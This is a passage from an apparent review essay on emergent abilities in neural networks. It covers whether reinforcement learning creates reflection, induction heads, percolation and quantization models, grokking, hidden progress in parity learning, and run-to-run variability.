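The evidence is mixed. *SRPO* (2025), another large reinforcement-learning project, reports that its model did little checking early in training but later showed clear reflection and backtracking, which surprised the researchers. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) compared several base models under this kind of training and found distinct patterns in each, so results from one model family are a poor guide to another.

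### Where the word came from

The most detailed investigation, *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, October 2026), traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. It examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from base models in which the word was practically absent. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the model still used "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 such base models began using the word after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning from other models.

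In OLMo-3, whose developers released every training stage, the word was nearly absent after the main pre-training. It rose to about four uses per 1,000 tokens in a later stage, whose data included worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning then multiplied a habit that the model already had. Four of the cases that Kou and colleagues studied show how loosely the word and the accuracy are connected:

| Model and starting point | Accuracy before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
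|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B, from a base without the word | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → below 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner 4B, from a base almost without it | 71.2% → 79.0% | below 0.01 → 0.29 |
| OLMo-3 7B, from a base that used it | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, after fine-tuning on 512 solutions full of "Wait" | 41.0% → 77.6% | 7.52 → 0 |

The last model stopped using the word completely while its accuracy nearly doubled, so the improvement can't depend on the word. Reinforcement learning seems to have introduced the word only in the General-Reasoner run. Part of Open-Reasoner-Zero's huge gain comes from the prompt, which weakens what looks like the best evidence for a new ability. Kou and colleagues note that its base model scores low under the template they used, and a template that suited the base model better would have made the improvement look smaller.

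Kou and colleagues counted uses of the word "wait", but a model can check its work without writing it. All their runs used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, much smaller than DeepSeek's. Their results show that the word is a poor sign of newly acquired reflection, but they don't rule out that reflection itself was new in some of these models.

### Adding abilities or making them more frequent

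Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained this way. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when each had many attempts and only one had to succeed. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied the same year, in *ProRL*, that longer training produced models that could solve problems the base model never solved, however many attempts it had.

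Counting a problem as solved if any of many attempts succeeds can credit a model for lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in 1,000 chance of being right, and 1,000 guesses per problem would produce at least one correct answer for 63% of problems. A base model's success after very many attempts therefore shows an ability only if someone checks the reasoning.

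The idea of making existing behaviour more frequent has a similar difficulty. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability above zero, so in a sense this is all training can ever do. To distinguish it from creating a new ability, researchers have to say how rare a behaviour must be before they call it absent. Raising a success rate from 30% to 80% is plainly sharpening, but raising it from one in a billion to 80% would count as a new ability for any practical purpose.

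In their review of earlier work, Kou and colleagues say that reinforcement learning with checkable answers mostly sharpens existing capability. DeepSeek's own view is closer to this than talk of an "aha moment" suggests. In the *Nature* version of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write that pre-trained models have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks" and describe the training as a way to unlock it. They also write that reflection "seemed to emerge organically" during training.

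An experiment by Kou and colleagues does not clearly support either side. They gave OLMo-3 the opening steps of a solution, sometimes with a planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, "wait" followed 47.1% of the openings with an error and 19.9% of those without; afterwards, it followed 73.7% and 25.4%. If the training had only made the word more common, its use after correct openings should have risen much more than it did. The model already had the habit of objecting before training, but training made it better at objecting in the right places.

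Estimates of how often a model reflects can depend on who labels its sentences. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3 and estimated that genuine revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during training. A language model's labels for the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it wrongly counted many of the base model's sentences as revisions. Claims that base models already reflect could rest on the same mistake.

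### A concept that prompts could not yet reach

Image generators are a cleaner case because researchers can choose which concepts the training pictures contain. For *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Core Francisco Park and colleagues trained small models on artificial pictures of simple objects that varied in colour and size. The training set had large red, large blue and small red objects, but no small blue ones. To draw a small blue object, a model had to handle colour and size separately and combine them in a new way.

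Park and colleagues tracked what the models drew throughout training. At a certain point the direction of learning turned sharply. From about then on, the researchers could produce the missing combination by adjusting numbers inside the network, but the ordinary prompt for it did not work until later in training. Someone who tested with prompts alone would have dated the ability too late. Their surprise at that later date would have come from the test, although a fairly sudden change had already happened inside the network.

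These were toy models, and Park and colleagues only hypothesize that larger generators have hidden abilities of the same kind. For most abilities of a language model, nobody knows in advance which internal numbers to adjust.

### What would show that an ability was absent

One successful search proves that an ability was present, provided the search did not create it. Prompts can give away answers, and light training can add a new behaviour. When Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only 64 solutions that used "Wait", it went from almost never writing the word to using it 1.6 times per 1,000 tokens. Researchers can check for this by applying the same procedure to a model that could not have had the ability, such as a much smaller model or a much earlier version. If the procedure works there too, it probably created the ability. In the experiments of Park and colleagues, the same internal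 adjustments failed early in training, which is good evidence that they did not supply the missing ability.

A failed search for an ability proves less than a successful one, because it covers only the methods that somebody tried. The OLMo-3 base model writes "wait" 4.62 times per 1,000 tokens on school mathematics problems. With the standard prompt for MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the rate is 0.03, which is below the level that Kou and colleagues treat as absence. A researcher who had used only that exam would have concluded that the model lacked the habit.

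If a behaviour never appears in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). The base model of Open-Reasoner-Zero produced no "wait" in 424,454 tokens, which puts the rate below about seven per million tokens. A larger sample would lower this limit, but the limit applies only to the prompts and sampling settings tested.

The evidence that an earlier model lacked an ability is strong when different methods fail to find it in that model but succeed with a later one, since the later success shows that the methods can detect it. The evidence is stronger if researchers have also searched the training data for examples and looked inside the network for the steps the task requires. Few claims about commercial models meet this standard, because outsiders seldom have the earlier versions or the training data.

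General-Reasoner's base model could produce the word "wait", but did so only once in 434,190 tokens. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit of writing it was latent, because a late stage of pre-training included more scientific, coding and reasoning text. However, the developers do not make clear whether that text contained written-out reasoning of the relevant kind.

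## Abilities that need several components to work together

A model that fails every test of an ability may already have most of what the ability requires. Some abilities depend on several *components*, which are parts of a trained network that each perform an identifiable step. Suppose an ability needs two components, each of which works some fraction of the time, and the model succeeds only when both work. If they fail independently, the success rate is the product of the two fractions. Raising one fraction from 0.1 to 0.9 leaves the success rate at 0 while the other is at 0. Once the other reaches 0.5, the model succeeds 45% of the time, and a tester who saw only the success rate would have missed all the earlier progress.

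### Where the multiplication happens

Multiplication also produced the steep *p*^*L* curves, so a steep curve alone doesn't show whether anything changed abruptly inside the network. The multiplication can come from the scoring rule, as with exact match, or from the task, as in Barak's program of 100 steps. It can also come from the network itself, when one component's output is useless until another component uses it. The probability of a single token can then rise abruptly, and partial credit can't smooth that rise, because a single token has no parts to give credit for.

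A product inside the network also delays learning. In the simplest case, the output is *a* × *b*, the right output is 1, and the loss is (1 − *ab*)²/2. Gradient descent then moves *a* according to

slope of the loss for *a* = −*b*(1 − *ab*)

While *b* is close to zero, changing *a* hardly affects the loss, so training hardly moves *a*. The same holds for *b* while *a* is small. Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. If both numbers start at 0.01, their product takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1, but only another 2.2 to reach 0.9. If both start at 0.001, the product takes 5.8 units to reach 0.1, and the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 still takes 2.2. A single number trained alone towards 1 improves fastest at the start and passes 0.9 after 2.3 units. Saxe and colleagues solved the equations for a broader class of such networks in 2014. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of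 Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) cites their solutions as an explanation of plateaus followed by rapid transitions.

### Two attention heads that continue a repeated pattern

The best-studied case in language models involves *attention heads*. These are components of the *transformer*, the network design behind most current language models. For each token, an attention head gives weights to the tokens before it and copies information forward from those with high weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, examined how two heads in different layers can continue a pattern. Suppose a text has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and has just reached "Mrs" again. Treating each word as one token, the steps are:

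1. A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer attaches to every token a record of the token before it. "Dursley" now carries the record "preceded by Mrs".
2. At the new "Mrs", an *induction head* in a later layer searches for a token whose record matches "Mrs". It finds "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies what it found, which raises the probability that the next word is "Dursley".

Without the records, a search for "Mrs" would lead back to the earlier "Mrs" instead of the word after it. Only the induction head uses the records for this prediction. The pair also works on random sequences of tokens, so it is following a rule rather than a memorised list of common phrases.

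Olsson and colleagues measured when this ability forms by comparing a model's average loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. A model that makes good use of earlier text should do better on the 500th. The advantage stayed below 0.15 until training had covered about 2.5 billion tokens, and reached about 0.4 by 5 billion. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window, perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for the large models, and the average training loss showed a small bump there. Since all these measures are continuous, exact-match scoring cannot have caused the change.

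The models' predictions of individual words changed as expected from the mechanism. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The timing alone could be a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the network. A one-layer model cannot build an induction head in the usual way, because the second head needs the first head's output, and one-layer models never went through the change. The researchers then modified the design so that a head could also match a token by the one before it, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. After this modification, one-layer models acquired the ability and deeper models acquired it earlier. When the researchers removed induction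 heads from small trained models made only of attention heads, the models lost almost all of their advantage at later tokens.

This is strong causal evidence for small models. For their full-scale models, of up to 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues reported no removals, and they recorded some of these models at only 15 points in training. They suggest that the change might have another cause: the model might at that moment learn to combine layers in general, with induction heads as only one of several results. They also found heads in a large model that copied random sequences and matched words across English, French and German, so the same components can do more than literal copying.

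Their measure also complicates the idea that in-context learning comes with size. After the change, the advantage was about 0.4 in models of many sizes. Larger models make better use of solved examples in a prompt, but this measure does not show the difference. One reason may be that larger models already predict the 50th token better, which makes a further gain of 0.4 harder to achieve.

In a simplified transformer, the change is quite orderly. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training on a minimal task stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and found that three of those dimensions account for the formation of the induction head. The time the head takes to form grows with the square of the input length. At least in this small system, the three dimensions provide the kind of coarse-graining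 that Krakauer and colleagues ask for, because they can be used to predict what a much larger set of weights will do.

### When scattered links form one network

Two components are few enough to follow one by one. With a great many, an abrupt change can come from how they are connected, even if no single connection is special. Imagine a million villages without roads, and a government that builds roads between pairs of villages chosen at random. Let *c* be the average number of roads per village, and *S* the share of villages in the largest connected group. A village has on average *cS* roads into that group, so the chance that it has none is exp(−*cS*). Villages without such a road are the ones outside the group, which gives

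*S* = 1 − exp(−*cS*)

| Roads built | Average roads per village, *c* | Share in the largest group, *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 450,000 | 0.9 | about 0 |
| 550,000 | 1.1 | 0.18 |
| 750,000 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 0.80 |

Below *c* = 1 there are only small clusters, and a new road usually joins one of them to another. Above it, a large group exists and quickly absorbs the small ones. *S* starts to climb steeply from zero at the threshold, rather than jumping, and the bend becomes sharper as the number of villages grows. Physicists call this kind of reorganisation a *phase transition*, and the study of how links form large clusters is called *percolation*. The change is real whether or not anyone predicts it: an observer who extrapolated from the first 450,000 roads would expect the largest group to remain tiny, while one who knew the equation could name the threshold before construction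 began.

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, applied this idea to how a network learns which words can go together. Suppose the training text mentions a man walking, a stoic man and a lawyer walking, but never a stoic lawyer. "Lawyer" is linked to "stoic" through "walk" and "man", so a learner that follows the links could infer that lawyers can be stoic. "Telephone" occurs only with "ring", so no chain connects it to the other words and the learner has no reason to infer that telephones can be stoic.

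Researchers built an artificial language with 900 nouns and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes, and trained a small transformer on it. The network learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects fit together, going from almost no correct combinations to nearly all. Shortly afterwards it also improved at unscrambling sentences and at building sentences from given words. The losses dropped at the same points, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause these improvements.

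Learning which descriptions fit which nouns took much longer. At first the network was right about 10% of the time, the same as guessing among ten classes. Its accuracy then rose steadily to 30–35%. If it had relied only on pairs it had seen together, it could have reached at most 20%, so it must have inferred some of the others.

For links between two kinds of things, such as nouns and properties, the percolation threshold is about √(nouns × properties) links. A class with 90 nouns and 1,800 properties would therefore need about 400 of its 162,000 possible pairs. The theory cannot give the exact training step at which the climb begins, because a network may have to see a pair many times before learning it. But it does predict that, with the number of nouns fixed, four times as many properties should double the number of training steps before the climb begins.

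The experiment confirmed this square-root rule for the network's own descriptions, both for the share that were valid and for the average probability of a valid property, which is a continuous measure. For unscrambling, the wait before the ability appeared grew as the number of properties to the power of 1.5, so four times as many properties made the wait eight times as long. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this. When they doubled the number of nouns, that power rose to nearly 2, while the rule for descriptions stayed the same. Percolation therefore predicted when the network would acquire the underlying structure, but not when it would be able to use that structure in another task. The match in timing is also only indirect evidence that clusters of concepts inside the network join up as villages do.

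Lubana and colleagues would call a capability emergent only if improvement on a task is nonlinear, several tasks improve together, and the model learns a structure in the data that explains the improvement. This is a much stricter test than a single steep curve. Krakauer and colleagues list adding links to a graph as a typical way that emergent properties arise.

### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

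*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains how pre-training loss could fall smoothly even if abilities arrive abruptly. It assumes that a model learns many separate skills, called *quanta*, in order of usefulness, and that the model either has a skill or lacks it. It also assumes that the usefulness of skills follows a power law, so the share of predictions that need skill number *k* is proportional to *k*^−(α+1), for some α above zero.

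Assume for simplicity that each prediction needs exactly one skill and that every missing skill costs the same. The avoidable loss is then proportional to the share of predictions whose skill is still missing. Adding up the power law over all skills beyond the first *n* gives

avoidable loss ∝ *n*^−α

With α = 0.4, a model with 10 skills lacks the right one for 31% of predictions. With 100 skills the figure is 13%, and with 1,000 it is 5%. Learning the hundredth skill lowers that figure by only about 0.05 percentage points, which nobody would notice on a graph of the average, but it determines whether the model can handle the predictions that need that skill.

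Michaud and colleagues trained networks on an artificial problem made of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to report whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a string of bits was odd or even. A network that uses only two of the three bits can do no better than chance, so the task rules out partial success. Some subtasks appeared more often than others, with frequencies that followed a power law. Loss on individual subtasks stayed level and then dropped, generally earlier for the more frequent subtasks. The average loss over all 500 fell as a smooth power law.

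Whether language works like this is much less certain. Michaud and colleagues followed the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. Loss fell sharply at one size for some tokens, but at several sizes for most. The theory fits these other tokens only if most predictions draw on many skills learned at different sizes. That may be true, but enough small steps can add up to almost any falling curve, so gradual improvement cannot count against the theory. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they concede that a smooth underlying process could be the simpler explanation. They also had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

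The sizes of the skills only weakly support the quantization model. Michaud and colleagues grouped predictions that seemed to use the same parts of the smallest model, and from these groups estimated that a skill's usefulness falls with its rank to the power of −1.24. The loss curve implied −1.08. The two agree within the uncertainty of at least 0.2, but quite different theories could also fit within such a wide margin. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which also assumes discrete skills, reports that the quantization model predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training steps.

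The original model also treats skills as independent. Minniti and colleagues let skills build on one another. They propose that training favours a skill according to how often it is needed for predictions, divided by how hard it is to learn given the skills already present. In one experiment, the loss on each of 64 small tasks fell sharply at a different time, and the drop in their average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop for a typical single task.

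Another of their experiments combined two results, each 0 or 1, by a rule whose answer is 1 unless both results are 1. One component is useful alone here because the answer is certain when its result is 0, though the network has to guess when it is 1. So the loss on one such task fell to an intermediate level, paused there, and fell again when the network learned the other component. Needing several components therefore doesn't always produce a single jump, but it does when each component is useless without the others, as with the bits above.

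The training data also affected the order in which the networks learned tasks. They learned the simpler tasks first when the combined tasks built on them were only slightly more common, but mostly learned the combined tasks first, apparently by a direct shortcut, when those were five times as common. Someone who knew exactly which components a combined task could be built from would still have predicted the wrong order in the second case.

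### Combined skills in large language models

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Maya Okawa and colleagues studied an image generator on an artificial task. As Lubana and colleagues summarise the argument, a model cannot do well on a combined task until it has acquired the abilities the task combines, and then it improves suddenly.

The steep rise in Okawa's result could be the *p*^*L* effect again, with three attributes (shape, colour and size) in place of *L* tokens. If the three abilities are independent, the jump appears because only fully correct pictures are counted, and whether it matters depends on whether a picture with one wrong attribute is still useful. The result is therefore good evidence that combined abilities can rise steeply while their parts improve steadily, but weaker evidence than the induction heads that components interact inside the network.

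In all these artificial systems, the researchers knew what the components were because they had put them into the data, but there is no such list for ordinary text. A large model may also have several partial methods for the same task, and if each helps a little, the score will rise gradually even though the model learns some components suddenly. Michaud and colleagues' theory would also need to explain exam scores. Du and colleagues found that their models stayed at chance on such exams until the loss was low enough, which is what a missing component would cause. But comparing scores with losses, as they did, isn't enough to determine whether a component was missing or which one it was.

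In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied real language models more directly, testing nine models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters at about 20 points during the first trillion tokens of training. Of their 91 tasks, 53 were simple, such as turning "write" into "writing" or putting a word in capitals. The other 38 chained simple tasks together, for example to turn "write" into "WRITING". The models mostly learned combined tasks after the simple tasks they were made from. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic came near the end.

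This suggests that abilities appear in a less haphazard order than a list of surprises would imply. It does not show that any of them appeared suddenly, because Liu and colleagues ordered them only by when each score passed a fixed level, which a gradually rising score also does. It also does not show that the models built the combined skills out of the simple ones. The researchers scored every task by exact match, so a model that gets each of two independent steps right half the time scores 50% on the simple tasks but 25% on the combined task. Accuracy on the combined task reaches 50% only when accuracy on each step reaches about 71%, so the combined ability would appear later even if neither skill helped the model to learn the other.

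The consistency of the order also depends on the choice of threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead dated each ability from when a model reached a certain fraction of its own best score, the order was no longer consistent across models.

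## Weight changes in training: sudden learning and differences between runs

Although training changes a network's weights in small steps, the network often trains for a long time without visible improvement and then improves greatly within a short part of the run. The product *a* × *b* is the simplest example, since each factor hardly changes while the other is near zero. The same mathematics can also predict when the improvement will come and explain why one network learns different things at very different times.

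### Strong patterns come first, weak ones later

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) analysed a network with two layers of weights and units that only multiply and add. The second layer therefore doesn't expand what the network can compute, but it changes how the network learns.

Suppose the inputs are the names of animals and plants, and the outputs are their features. Whether something is an animal or a plant affects many features at once, which makes this distinction a strong pattern in the data. The difference between a robin and a canary affects only a few, so it is a weak pattern. A standard piece of algebra splits such data into separate patterns and gives each one a strength *s*. Let *u* be the strength with which the network currently represents a pattern. It is the product of two numbers, *a* from one layer and *b* from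 the other, and training should raise it from nearly zero to *s*. Gradient descent changes each number at a rate that depends on the other:

τ d*a*/d*t* = *b*(*s* − *ab*) and τ d*b*/d*t* = *a*(*s* − *ab*)

Here τ is a unit of time, which is shorter when the training steps are larger. If *a* and *b* start out equal they stay equal, and the two rules combine into one:

τ d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

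Growth is slow at first because *u* is small, and slow at the end because *s* − *u* is small. It is fastest halfway. Solving the equation gives the time at which *u* reaches half of *s*, where *u*₀ is its starting value:

half-learning time = τ ln(*s*/*u*₀ − 1) / (2*s*)

With *u*₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 3 reaches the halfway point at about 1.3τ, and a pattern of strength 1 at about 3.5τ. The table shows both patterns in the same network. The error is half the sum of the squared differences between *u* and *s*.

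| Time (in units of τ) | Strong pattern, *s* = 3 | Weak pattern, *s* = 1 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

At time 2, the total error has fallen by 91%, but the network still appears to have learned almost nothing about the weak pattern. Yet *u* for that pattern has already grown about fiftyfold, at a steady rate of roughly sevenfold per unit of time. This growth has little effect on the error until *u* is a sizeable fraction of *s*.

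As with the product *a* × *b*, a smaller starting value delays the rise but does not make it less steep. Anyone who measured *s* in the training data and knew *u*₀ could predict before training when the jump would occur.

To get these exact solutions, Saxe and colleagues assumed uncorrelated inputs and special starting weights that keep the patterns from interfering with one another. Simulated networks that started from small random weights followed the formula reasonably well. So did a network with a nonlinear function in its units, although the researchers warned that this probably depended on the problem. They also showed that in the linear case the error has no false minima, where training could settle permanently on a worse solution, but only *saddle points*, where the error is almost flat but still falls in some direction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the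 Inside*, a survey of research on how networks work internally, report similar training patterns in other networks, which learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

### Grokking: a delay after perfect training scores

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described a more extreme delay, which they called *grokking*. They trained small transformers on artificial tasks such as modular division. The networks soon answered every training example correctly but did badly on examples they had not seen. After much more training, their scores on unseen examples often rose sharply.

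In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network was doing. Its task was addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock face, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It quickly reached 100% accuracy on the training sums but took around 10,000 *epochs*, or passes through the training set, to reach nearly 100% on the others.

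The finished network adds by rotation:

1. It converts each number *a* into an angle, 2π*ka*/113, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The whole number *k*, called a frequency, sets how far round the circle each extra unit goes.
2. It combines the angles for *a* and *b* with the school formula cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and its partner for sines. A full turn leads back to the start, which takes care of the wrapping at 113.
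3. For every possible answer *c*, it computes the cosine of the angle for *a* + *b* − *c*. This is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With *k* = 14, an answer too small by 8 gets 0.998, while the right answer gets 1. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results. If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the answer too small by 8 gets only 1.4.

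The researchers confirmed this account by removing parts of the network's output. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed everything else. Over all possible sums, the network produces about 1.4 million output scores, and waves at these five frequencies account for 95% of their variation. This makes the network a good candidate for emergence in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, because a few variables stand in for a very large number of details.

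Knowing the five frequencies allowed Nanda and colleagues to go back through the training run with two new measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when the output keeps only the five frequencies, so it shows how well the rotation method works by itself. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums when the output lacks those five frequencies, so it shows how well the network can manage from memory. The measures divide the run into three phases:

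| Epochs | Loss on training sums | Loss on unseen sums | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | It memorises answers and does not use the five frequencies |
| 1,400–9,400 | stays low | stays high | The rotation method gradually takes over from memory |
| 9,400–14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | The memorised answers fade away |

In the middle phase, neither ordinary loss changes. Excluded loss rises throughout, which means the network increasingly relies on rotation for sums it had memorised. *Weight decay*, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, probably drives this shift, because rotation solves the task with smaller weights than memorised answers require. The rotation method is in place well before the jump, but the remains of the memorised answers add noise to the output for unseen sums. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023),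 which extended this research to related tasks, the jump comes once the general method can compete with that noise.

The drop appears in the loss on unseen sums, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it. The network went from recalling answers to computing ones it had never seen. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and calls this a transition from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". The ability was new, but the network built it gradually, so someone who watched only the test score would have dated the important change thousands of epochs too late.

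The delay also depends heavily on the researchers' choices. With weaker weight decay the networks took much longer to generalise, and with no weight decay or similar constraint they didn't generalise at all. With enough training data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, and both fell sharply at the same time. In 2023 Vikrant Varma and colleagues derived predictions from the idea that memorising and generalising compete. One was that a network that had learned to generalise would lose the ability if trained further on too few examples. Barez and colleagues report that experiments confirmed this.

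### Progress that the loss does not show

Memorised answers hid the progress in modular addition, but progress can stay hidden even when there is nothing to memorise. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on the odd-or-even task that Michaud and colleagues later used as a building block. Given a string of *n* random bits, the network must determine whether a particular set of *k* bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and it must learn which *k* bits matter. The researchers generated new strings for every training step, so memorising old ones would not help.

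With 50 bits and three relevant positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. A guess with two correct positions scores no better than a guess with none. Most of the networks stayed at chance for a long time and then learned the task quickly. It looks as though training searched at random until it happened to find the answer.

Two observations rule out a blind search. Such a search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so a few of the million runs should have finished almost at once, but none did. Runs that shared their starting weights but saw different random strings also took similar amounts of time, while runs with different starting weights varied much more, so luck during the search mattered little.

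Barak and colleagues trace the result to the slope of the loss. Even at the start, the slope differs slightly between weights on relevant bits and weights on irrelevant ones, and training amplifies the difference step by step. For a single simplified unit, they proved that this difference shrinks as *n*^−(*k*−1)/2. With four relevant positions, making the string four times as long therefore makes the difference about eight times smaller, which helps explain why longer strings take so much more training. They also analysed an idealised network that multiplies *k* sums together, extending the product *a* × *b* to *k* factors. With three or more factors and long strings, this network spends nearly all its training time with an error rate above 49%, compared with 50% for guessing.

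To see the progress, the researchers tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It rose gradually during the plateau and behaved differently when a network trained on random answers. Windows on Theory places these results alongside the smoother scores of Schaeffer and colleagues, and in both cases a second measure reveals gradual change. In the parity task, however, even the loss is almost flat, so a more lenient score would not have revealed the progress, and one has to look at the weights.

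The plateau also depends on the network's design. Two of the designs, both wide networks with polynomial activation functions, had no plateau, and their error fell in roughly a straight line from the start. Someone who knew only that the task was parity could not have predicted whether there would be a jump.

### Most progress measures come after the event

These experiments suggest that measurable changes inside a network can begin long before a sudden gain in performance. But finding a quantity that rises smoothly before a jump proves very little, because weights move in small steps and most quantities calculated from them change gradually. Even the number of completed training steps rises smoothly before every jump. Nanda and colleagues therefore require a progress measure to precede the change and be causally linked to it. Their own measures meet this standard, since the network can't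 add without the five frequencies.

Restricted and excluded loss both depend on the list of five frequencies, which the researchers read off the finished network. Nobody had that list at epoch 5,000, so nobody could have used these measures to predict the jump. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when such a transition will happen.

The measure used for parity is better in this respect. Barak and colleagues took it from their theory of how the slope behaves, and it can be calculated during training without knowing which bits are relevant. An observer can use it to detect that the network is learning something, but not to tell what the network will be able to do. This limitation hardly matters on a task that the researchers chose themselves, but it is serious in a language model that is learning thousands of things at once.

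Internal changes have preceded visible ones in language models as well. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Angelica Chen and colleagues in which attention heads that follow sentence structure formed before the model improved on a grammar test. Suppressing those heads delayed the improvement. In another case, the components that recall facts formed during a plateau in factual knowledge. Like induction heads, these components suggest that the laboratory examples are relevant to language models. But Barez and colleagues add that nearly all the evidence for early warnings is retrospective, and that nobody has shown that the numerical results on grokking carry over to large-scale pre-training. Language models see far more data, usually with fewer repetitions, so they may be less likely to memorise first and generalise later.

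### How small a difference separates two runs

In the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, the starting weights affected when the network learned a pattern, but every run could still reach an equally good solution. Other networks are much more sensitive to their starting weights. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained an image classifier twice with the same random choices, but before the second run they changed one weight by the smallest amount the computer's number format allows. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313, and averages about 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

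After one epoch the two accuracies were 25.74% and 25.56%. After three they were 41.27% and 30.85%. By the end of training, at epoch 500, they were close again, at 90.12% and 90.0%. The researchers repeated the experiment many times, changing a different weight each time. These tiny changes produced nearly as much variation between the final models as all the usual sources of randomness combined.

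Across 100 runs with different starting weights, accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, but pairs of models disagreed on an average of 10.7% of the test images. If two models with 90% accuracy made unrelated mistakes, they would disagree on at least 18%. So one could forecast the next model's accuracy very well from earlier runs, but not which images it would get wrong.

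Even a fixed random seed does not fully determine the result. Some of the software that runs networks on graphics processors adds numbers in an order that varies from run to run, which slightly changes the rounding. Summers and Dinneen found that this alone caused about as much variation as new starting weights. When they kept the runs identical for 50 epochs and then let the random choices differ, the final models varied almost as much as when the runs differed from the start. In the parity experiments, by contrast, the starting weights mattered more than the random strings, so results from one task are a poor guide to which source of chance matters in another.

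Havlík compares this sensitivity to the butterfly effect in weather and counts it as one of the signs that the abilities of large networks are genuinely emergent. The comparison is reasonable, but the inference is weak. The image classifiers were extremely sensitive, yet they reached almost the same accuracy every time. The linear networks of Saxe and colleagues produced steep jumps, although their starting weights had only a mild, calculable effect on the timing. Sensitivity makes a network's exact weights hard to predict. Whether it also makes an *ability* hard to predict depends on how the ability varies across runs, which an overall accuracy score doesn't show.

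### Runs that split into failures and successes

Most graphs of ability against scale show one training run for each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained each model size with 200 random seeds on an addition task and 250 on a counting task. In the addition task, small transformers were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits, written in reverse order with extra marks to help align the digits, and then had to add 40-digit numbers. In the counting task, the training sequences had up to 30 items and the test sequences had 60.

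At many model sizes, the results were *bimodal*, forming two separate clusters. Runs in one cluster had learned a method that worked on longer sequences and runs in the other had not, although both groups had trained on the same kind of data with the same settings. As the models grew, the share of successful runs on addition and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common score across all runs jumped from low to high at the size where successes began to outnumber failures.

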